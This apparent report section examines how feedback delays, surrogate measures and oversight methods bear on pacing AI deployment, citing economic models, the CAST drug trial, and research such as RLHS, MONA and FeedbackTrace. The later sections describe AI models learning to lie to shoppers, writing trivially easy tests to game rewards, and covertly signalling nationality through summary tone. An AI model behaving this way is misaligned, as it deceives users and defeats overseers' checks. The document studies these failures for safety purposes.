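In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will usually have time to learn from results because AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

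Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this delay to safety. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much companies could expand driving from one round to the next. In this report's terms, this gradual expansion keeps the number of unresolved cases in proportion to the number of resolved ones. Regulators also impose limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain the norm for highly consequential tasks. In other areas, they argue, adoption is slow because organizations need years to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

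Whether adoption is slow enough depends on how long the results take. For failures so rare that none has yet appeared, the rule of three gives a rough test. A perfect record allows for no more than one failure among the unresolved cases only if use takes at least 2.4 times as long to double as the results take to arrive. Use could therefore double every seven months with a 90-day delay, but only about every seven years with a three-year delay. Adoption over several decades would easily be slow enough for the 90-day delay but might not be for the three-year one.

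A small share of working hours can also include a great many decisions. Breast screening is closely regulated, its AI was tested in a randomized trial, and radiologists still read the images, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Even so, the software had processed millions of mammograms before the trial's main result was available. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctors' own diagnoses. The failure supports their case for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool.

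Their argument is also much weaker for updates than for new products. A hospital may need years to choose a system, train its staff and reorganize its work. Installing the next version requires little of this, so a fault in an update can reach every existing user within days. Some of the legal limits have also been delayed since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act as an example of strict requirements for high-risk systems, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

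AI companies can adopt their own models even faster, because they don't have to persuade a customer first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that uses a new model to build the next one is deploying it. This weakens the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between deployment, where they see the main risks, and the pace of development, which they consider less relevant.

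### A waiting period before building the next model

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests delaying one kind of deployment. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

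Anthropic has committed to only 14 days. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the postponement had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A short delay can be useful for such work because the engineers don't have to wait for outcomes in the outside world.

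Critics think the waiting periods are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six generations of models would add up to just 84 days before humans might lose control. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers in the simulation carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. This explanation is plausible, though the figures depend on a speculative model of AI progress.

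A waiting period can produce late evidence only if people use the new model for something else in the meantime and the results come in before the wait ends. If each result takes 30 days, a 90-day wait yields results for decisions from the first 60 days, and a 14-day wait yields none. If results take 90 days, as they do at the tax office, the first would arrive just as the longest proposed wait ended.

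A 14-day wait would be long enough to notice a deleted database or score forecasts of the next day's events. A new system needs 50 days to enter ForecastBench's main ranking, so a 60-day wait would be enough. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a 60-day wait would have ended too soon and a 90-day wait would have left 18 days to respond. Counting interval cancers would take at least eight times as long as the longest proposed wait.

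Waiting, however long, would not directly show whether the model can be trusted to build its successor, because the rule forbids that work. If a model introduced a subtle flaw into the next one, the evidence would appear only afterward. Its record on other tasks might offer some clues, but Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause protects the public from the models' mistakes, but it means fewer people use them, so there are fewer results to learn from.

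## Waiting for evidence, or deploying in order to get it

An operator who doesn't want to rely on late evidence can postpone deployment until more is known. But some evidence comes only from use, so waiting delays it too. Economists first studied this problem in decisions about forests and wilderness and have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both concluded that when planners could learn more by waiting, those who act on today's average estimates will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

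Suppose a town can build a road through a forest. The road would be worth $30 million a decade for two decades. The forest is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $45 million a decade, and a study will show which by the end of the first decade.

- If the town builds now, it gets 30 + 30 = $60 million.
- If it waits, it keeps the forest for the first decade, worth $27.5 million on average. It then builds the road if the forest turns out to be worth 10 and keeps the forest if it is worth 45. The second decade is therefore worth $37.5 million on average, and the total is $65 million.

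Without the study, waiting would yield only 27.5 + 30 = $57.5 million, and the town should build at once. The study adds $7.5 million to the value of waiting. Environmental economists call this added value the quasi-option value. Waiting without the study would cost the town $2.5 million, so the net gain from waiting with it is $5 million. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes the quasi-option value from the option value used in investment theory, which corresponds to the net gain. Waiting is justified only if the quasi-option value exceeds the cost of the delay.

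If the town could restore the forest at no cost after ten years, it should build at once and expect $67.5 million (30 + 37.5). If the study took longer than ten years, waiting would lose $2.5 million. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That summer, Acemoglu and Lensman first circulated *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (published in 2024), which uses a model to examine whether slowing down a promising technology can ever make sense.

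In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so λ = 0.05 means a 5% chance each year and an average wait of 20 years. The disaster damages every sector that is using the new technology, and each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back. They give the example of schools that cannot get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

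Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, μ falls to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and 3.3% after 40.

Let Q and Q′ be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g and g′ their growth rates, and r the rate at which society discounts the future. A disaster does yearly damage of h times Q′, where h is at least 1. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

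Q′ − Q > μλη × [Q/(r − g) + (h − 1)Q′/(r − g′)]

The left side is the extra output from adopting this year instead of next, and the right side is the expected loss from doing so. A disaster strikes this year with probability μλ and traps the sector with probability η. A trapped sector permanently loses the old technology's output and also suffers any damage that exceeds the new technology's output.

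Adoption should be gradual because h differs between sectors. The least dangerous sectors meet the condition first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, h ranges from 1 to 5, η is one half, r is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The condition then gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming (μ) | Sectors that should have adopted if g′ = 2.6% | If g′ = 3.8% |
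|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| Full adoption | | about year 43 | about year 59 |

Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should take longer to spread. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and in a trapped sector that damage keeps growing. With growth of 2.6%, a permanent loss counts for 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 times its current yearly size. With growth of 3.8%, it counts for 500 times. A year's delay, by contrast, loses only one year's extra output. The faster technology is nevertheless slightly ahead in year 20 because its advantage over the old one appears sooner.

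This result holds only if the damages are large. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than the disaster destroys, faster growth is a reason for earlier adoption. The decades in the table are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to account for less severe disasters.

Private firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, damages in a sector are four times its output, and its firms bear only half of that. With the slower-growing technology, every sector would then adopt by about year 31 instead of year 43. They consider taxing early use, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

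Their case for waiting assumes that people learn at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads widely. But they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, or increase the risk.

### When harm shows only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Researchers can test a chatbot's answers in a laboratory, but they can't easily learn there how millions of pupils will study once they all have one.

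In Gans's model, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also does damage d, which is greater than b. The planner values second-period outcomes at δ times first-period ones. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second decision equals x, the share that uses AI in the first period, so the planner can learn about the harm only by allowing some use.

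Suppose the planner can reverse adoption. Full use yields b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if AI is harmless, so the expected benefit is (1 − μ)b. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Never using AI yields 0, so full use is worthwhile if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The 2024 draft has d − δb in the denominator, which appears to be a sign error. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the draft's formula would allow full use up to a 61% chance of harm, but the payoff is negative at 50%: 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55. The correct limit is 1.9/4.9, or 39%. Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 25%, so the chance to learn justifies a considerably larger risk.

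If adoption is irreversible, the share x must continue to use AI even after the planner discovers that it is harmful. The total payoff is then

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) · x(1 − x)

The first term is the payoff if the planner always moves to full use in the second period. The second term is the gain from discovering harm. The planner discovers it with probability μx and can then spare the remaining 1 − x of the economy a net loss of d − b. More early use makes discovery more likely but leaves less of the economy to protect.

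When μ is 25%, the first term is zero, and x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half. The planner should therefore start with half the economy if adoption is irreversible and all of it if adoption is reversible. The expected payoffs are about 0.17 and 0.675. In general, the best starting share is

x = ½ + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

or full use if this exceeds 1. The draft prints a different expression, which would give 57% here. Above a risk of about 28.6%, even the best starting share loses on average, so the planner should never start. The draft sets that limit at 33%.

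| Chance that AI is harmful | First-period use without learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | makes no difference | 100% | 50% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% or 100%, best 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning by use is therefore a strong reason to deploy early if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should keep part of the economy from adopting, and a pessimistic one should start only within a narrow range of risks. In the 2025 version, published in *Economic Policy*, Gans again concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

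If a laboratory test would detect a harmful AI with probability λ before anyone used it, then with the same numbers and μ at 25%, waiting for the test is worth 0.675λ. A test that detects only a quarter of harmful systems is therefore worth as much as irreversibly deploying AI in half the economy. The test can protect everyone, while deployment in half the economy reveals the harm only half the time and then protects only the other half.

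People often can't tell at the start whether they will be able to reverse the adoption of a technology. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments replaced leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon after learning of their harms. Switching away from petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors proved much harder because the alternatives had fallen behind. Even when people can reverse adoption, they may be unable to undo the harm, as with the children whom leaded petrol had already injured. In Gans's model, such injuries are part of the first-period damage, which the knowledge gained may justify.

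### A fatal first period or a late result

In both models, the harm from deploying early is limited, and the economy always survives, so the lessons can be used. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, half the sectors can switch back immediately after a disaster. Gans's model always has a second period. Neither model covers a first mistake that ends everything, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

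Suppose that full use of a harmful AI in Gans's first period also causes a final loss K. The limit for reversible adoption becomes

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb + K)

If K is 100 times the benefit of full use for one period, the highest acceptable chance of harm falls from 39% to 1.8%. The planner would still discover that AI was harmful, but the discovery would be useless. Gans's draft is mainly about harms with recent precedents, such as job losses and misinformation, and its case for early deployment is much more convincing for those.

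Rare, extreme harms also make a record without disasters misleading. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer who gains more from a technology than society does, or bears less of its harm. As long as no disaster occurs, the developer can remain just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. In the worst case, a tax proportional to development does not prevent this, and society's losses have no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore favour a hard cap on development, which the regulator raises only as its own evidence improves.

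Gans also assumes that the first result arrives before the second decision. If it arrives afterwards, the planner makes both decisions without it, so learning by use has no value. The limit for reversible adoption then drops from 39% back to 25%. At a 25% chance of harm, the payoff from full use drops from 0.675 to zero.

With more than two periods, a late result can still be useful, but its usefulness depends largely on what people do while they wait. Suppose AI can stay in use indefinitely, with the same b, d and δ, and that one period of full use is enough to reveal any harm after a delay. The planner could keep using AI throughout the delay, or use it for one period and then stop until the result arrives. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which each plan is better than never starting.

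| Delay until the result, in periods | Keep using AI | Use it once, then stop and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 45% | 70% |
| 10 | 34% | 60% |
| 20 | 28% | 42% |

If results take ten periods to arrive, continued use exposes people to ten periods of possible harm, and most of that use adds nothing to the first result. The need for evidence is therefore a poor reason to keep expanding a system's use before the first results arrive. Medical researchers already avoid this by treating a limited number of patients and following them for years before offering a drug widely.

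### Combining use with waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in one model. People can learn by expanding a technology, by letting time pass, or both, since some side effects become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale. In the model, the technology is irreversible, so its scale can never shrink.

A regulator in this model doesn't know what the developer has learned or exactly what the developer wants. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose based on its own information. A developer with worrying private evidence may go more slowly, which is good for society, and an overly enthusiastic one cannot exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology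 has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy that both achieves the best worst-case outcome and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

To calculate the cap, which the theorem doesn't supply, the regulator has to estimate the probability that the technology is harmful, the damage it would do at each scale, and how quickly evidence will arrive. A regulator who badly underestimates the feedback delay will take the lack of evidence of harm so far as a sign of safety and raise the cap too soon.

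Small trials are a simpler way to combine use with waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or test it in a limited trial, then release or withdraw it after the trial. This works well if a small trial can reveal the harm without causing much of it, but less well for harms that appear only at scale, such as the effects of millions of people relying on the same advice.

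Trials also have to produce lessons that remain useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, warns that early deployment doesn't always do this. Lessons that apply only to one fragile system may be worth little once the firm changes systems. A pilot that develops tests the firm can reuse with any model can be more valuable, even though it involves far fewer decisions.

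### When waiting is the greater danger

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If regulators spend a year studying a drug that turns out to work, some patients who could have lived will die. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used delayed medicines as an example in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which criticizes strong versions of the precautionary principle that call for action against any possible serious harm, even without proof. Sunstein objects that every option carries risks, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both the drug and the delay.

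Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait for evidence or deploy. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something irreplaceable. A patient's death is an irreplaceable loss, but it leaves doctors as free as before to change how they treat the next patient.

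Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year. A new drug has a 90% chance of saving them all and a 10% chance of saving nobody and killing 2,000 other patients. A small trial would settle the question in a year. Treating everyone now would, on average, save 900 people and kill 200, so waiting for the trial would lead to 700 more deaths. Waiting would be better only if the chance of harm were above one third.

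The timing condition applies to the disease as well as the drug. A result that arrives in a year is useless to a patient with three months to live, and waiting for it is itself an irreversible decision. Such a patient may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person should refuse.

The objection therefore succeeds when people can change course later either way and waiting is expected to lead to worse results. In the drug example, doctors can start treatment now and stop after a year, or wait a year and then start, so option value is no reason to prefer either course. The objection is also strong when people would learn nothing from the delay, or when they would miss an opportunity that won't return. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes both of these points.

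The case for deploying in order to get evidence is much weaker when deployment could make it impossible to choose again but waiting would not. Suppose delaying an AI system by a year would forgo $1 billion in benefits, and tests during that year would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The tests would prevent $5 billion of expected loss, which is more than the delay would cost. If waiting also carried a risk of catastrophe, for instance because the system could help stop a deadly pandemic, the expected loss from that risk would have to be subtracted from the benefit of the tests.

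If real use were the only way to discover the danger, a year's delay would cost $1 billion and leave the risk unchanged. The operator would then have to give up the system or accept an expected loss of $10 billion, which people especially concerned with avoiding catastrophe would count as even larger.

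## Early signals and simulated outcomes in place of the real result

An operator may not have to choose between waiting and deploying if something available sooner can substitute for the late result. In the kidney example, suppose a blood test after one month of treatment predicts the damage that the follow-up study finds at twelve months. D + R then falls from fourteen months to three, and the correction reaches even the first patients before their damage becomes permanent at six months.

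All of this depends on the blood test. If the drug harms kidneys in a way the test doesn't detect, the hospital gets a falsely reassuring result eleven months early and may prescribe more of the drug because of it.

### Predicting a late result from early ones

An early signal is a measurement that people can get soon and use in place of a result that comes late. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early signals. One of its examples is a trial of smaller school classes, where officials care about the pupils' later earnings but have to decide when they have only test scores.

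The method needs two sets of data. The trial shows how smaller classes change test scores. Older records, from people outside the trial, show how test scores relate to earnings. The surrogate index is then

surrogate index = expected late outcome, given the early measures and a person's background

Suppose that in the older records each extra point in maths is associated with $100 more in yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with $50 more. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 6, the predicted effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 6 × $50 = $700 a year.

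This prediction is right on average under three assumptions. The first is that the groups in the trial are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that small classes affect later earnings only through the early measures, so that pupils with the same scores and background earn the same on average whether or not they were in small classes. If small classes also teach persistence worth $300 a year that the tests miss, the true effect is $1,000 rather than the predicted $700. If they do some harm that the tests miss, the true effect is below $700 and could be negative.

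The last assumption, comparability, is that early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the older records and in the trial. In Athey and colleagues' example from online advertising, people who click on an informative advert often buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index built on the informative adverts would rate it far too highly.

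Adding more early measures, such as the time people spend on the seller's website, makes surrogacy more plausible. But Athey and colleagues prove that, without the late outcomes of people in the trial, no data can test the three assumptions together. If surrogacy fails and the late outcome can take any value, the data cannot rule out any effect, however harmful. For yes-or-no outcomes such as survival, Athey and colleagues derive limits on the error when either surrogacy or comparability fails, but only if the other assumption holds.

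Early measures can mislead even if an intervention affects the late outcome only through them, because a hidden factor may influence both the measures and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that short-term engagement could then rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for handling such factors.

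### Nine years of results from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme whose long-term effect they already knew. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and used records from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations to learn how early employment, earnings and benefits predict employment over nine years.

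| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the early effect is assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The programme's early effect was much larger than its lasting one, so anyone who assumed the early effect would continue would have estimated almost twice the actual benefit.

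In the first row, however, the index after one quarter was 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so it looked precise but was wrong by more than five points. The standard error measures uncertainty from limited data and does not cover a failure of surrogacy. Athey and colleagues could tell that one quarter was too few and six were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

Technology companies often use simpler substitutes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on how companies estimate long-run effects, describes one called the "autosurrogate". It is the short-run effect on a metric, measured after seven days, for example, and sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the right conversion factor after six quarters would have been 6.4/11.7, or about 0.55, but nobody could have known that in advance without evidence from similar programmes.

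### Drugs that improved the signal and killed patients

Many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are at greater risk of sudden death. Doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress these beats should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this.

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Patients entered the main comparison only if it did, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded, as judged by the early signal, in every patient who entered the comparison.

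NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). At the placebo group's rate, about 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs probably caused around 37 deaths. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, until excess deaths led them to stop it in August 1991.

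More early measures might not have helped. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and several other non-fatal problems were about as common with the drugs as with placebo, so an index that included them would have given little or no warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

They discovered the harm by counting deaths in a randomized comparison, which took less than two years because deaths were fairly common. If the drugs had killed one patient in 10,000, the trial could have expected only 0.08 extra deaths among 755 patients and would almost certainly have missed the harm.

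### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Training on human ratings has the same weakness when people rate advice before they see how it turns out. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If a chatbot admits this, the customer leaves without buying and rates the conversation 3 out of 5. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K, the customer buys it and gives a 5. A developer who trains on those ratings teaches the chatbot to lie. If the customer rated the conversation after unpacking the television, the rating might be a 1.

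Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation:

- The *foresight value* is the benefit that the user expects, given what the user believes after talking to the AI.
- The *hindsight value* is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, given what the user then decides to do.

The AI can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. It cannot raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, because claiming that a television has 8K resolution then does not change the simulated television. The conversation still affects what the user buys, so good advice earns a better score.

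In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A world model then simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome. They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small open models, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was both evaluator and world model. Each task had 10,000 pairs of conversations for training, and the evaluator chose the better conversation in each pair.

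They also measured how well the user actually did. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed the stated requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. For example, buying a suitable television for $1,600 when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200 scored 0.75. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

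| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, users' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. By the end, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Simulating outcomes, even with the weaker simulator, was enough to turn true utility from negative to positive.

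Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to talk to two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate ratings and the other with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
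| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Participants were not spending their own money, and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance, but the finding is still good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice.

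The chatbot experiment is weaker evidence about outcomes that are still unknown. The chatbot always had access to a table of the products' true features, so someone could have checked the claim about 8K resolution immediately. The kidney example has no such table. A simulator that does not model the drug's effect on kidneys would show the evaluator healthy patients, and training would then favour prescribing the drug.

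### Approving each step in advance

An overseer can also avoid the delay by judging the plan and never its outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, designed to prevent reward hacking, where an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, since an early step can make the later evaluation unreliable.

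Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an agent to set up rewards for later. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each step counts only for its own reward and the overseer's opinion of how useful it will be:

- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment, an AI model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got a reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, but the program earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests, because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 1 point either way, so the model gains nothing by choosing tests that are easier to pass.

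The experiment confirmed this. The model with ordinary training learned to write trivially easy tests, and its programs got high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model got lower rewards but wrote better programs. In a second experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants, while the MONA model did not. Both tasks had only two steps, and the programming model was instructed to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, so neither result shows how MONA would perform on long, realistic work.

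MONA does not have to wait for results, but a developer who uses it cannot train on late results, because approval must not depend on what actually happened. The developer can still withdraw a system because of them. The agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they consider too weak to need it.

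The overseer has to judge whether a step is likely to be useful, but doesn't have to detect bad behaviour. Like asking a mentor, this fails when nobody knows the answer, as with the kidney drug. Each step must also be small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, unlike the single command that deleted PocketOS's database.

To help the overseer in the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues simulated what each step would lead to, with a fixed copy of the model making the final decision. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries, which steered the copy's decision. The researchers cite this result against hindsight simulation and argue that it would be safer to judge plans in advance and to deal with single-step problems, such as flattery, by other means.

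They are right that simulated outcomes can reward manipulation of whoever acts in the simulation. Liang and colleagues prevent the AI's claims from affecting the simulated world, but the simulated user still has to hear those claims to decide. Their method is still better than MONA in the television example, because the lie takes only one step and MONA doesn't protect against one-step lies unless the overseer checks the claim.

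### Predicting what users will object to

People who use coding agents often discover hours later that the agent made a decision they would have refused. If another AI model could predict the objection from the agent's log, the user could decide in time. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a benchmark called FeedbackTrace. It contains 100 real programming sessions in which the user later responded to the agent's work by correcting or rejecting part of it, reporting a failure, or changing a requirement. The monitoring model sees the session up to that response and has to name the one decision that most needed the user's confirmation.

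Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision. The best of them cited a correct piece of evidence in 55 of the 100 sessions. Sun and colleagues then grouped the log by task, linking each request to the agent's actions and replies. This raised the top decision score to 0.52 and the top count of sessions with correct evidence to 61.

The model had been told that there was something to find in those sessions. For a harder test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 of those sessions with 50 in which the agent had made no decision the user needed to hear about. The table gives the results with the grouped log.

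| Monitoring model | Sessions correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught almost every bad decision, but only because it flagged almost every session. If one session in 100 contained a bad decision, even GLM-5.3 would raise about 29 false alarms for each correct one, and users would soon stop reading them.

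Models can probably do better on FeedbackTrace. When Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures, they found that the model had been given the relevant evidence every time, so a model that used the evidence better could have succeeded. But they had excluded any objection that depended on information unavailable beforehand. That was fair to the models, but it means that FeedbackTrace covers only mistakes that someone could have caught at the time, and only those that users noticed.

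### A failure that nobody has seen

Suppose an AI system writes new control software for a national power grid. The software is cheaper to run and prevents many small outages. But in a rare combination of extreme cold and equipment faults, it would cause a kind of failure that has never happened before, destroying transformers that take years to replace and leaving millions of people without power through the winter.

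A surrogate index would make things worse. In the older records, grids with fewer small outages probably also had fewer large ones, so the index would predict that the new software makes a disaster less likely. Doctors made the same kind of mistake with the arrhythmia drugs, but deaths soon revealed it, whereas the grid's operators would not discover theirs until the disaster happened.

A simulator can reveal a failure that has never occurred if the failure follows from physics that engineers already understand. But the runs have to include the conditions that cause it. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the disaster, the 20,000 outcomes needed for 10,000 comparisons would have only a 2% chance of including it. Engineers could run many more simulations of extreme cold, but they would first have to suspect that cold was a danger. And if the simulator leaves out the way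 the transformers fail, no number of runs will reveal the failure.

The disaster might also come after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation after *N* steps, when comparing two AI systems:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

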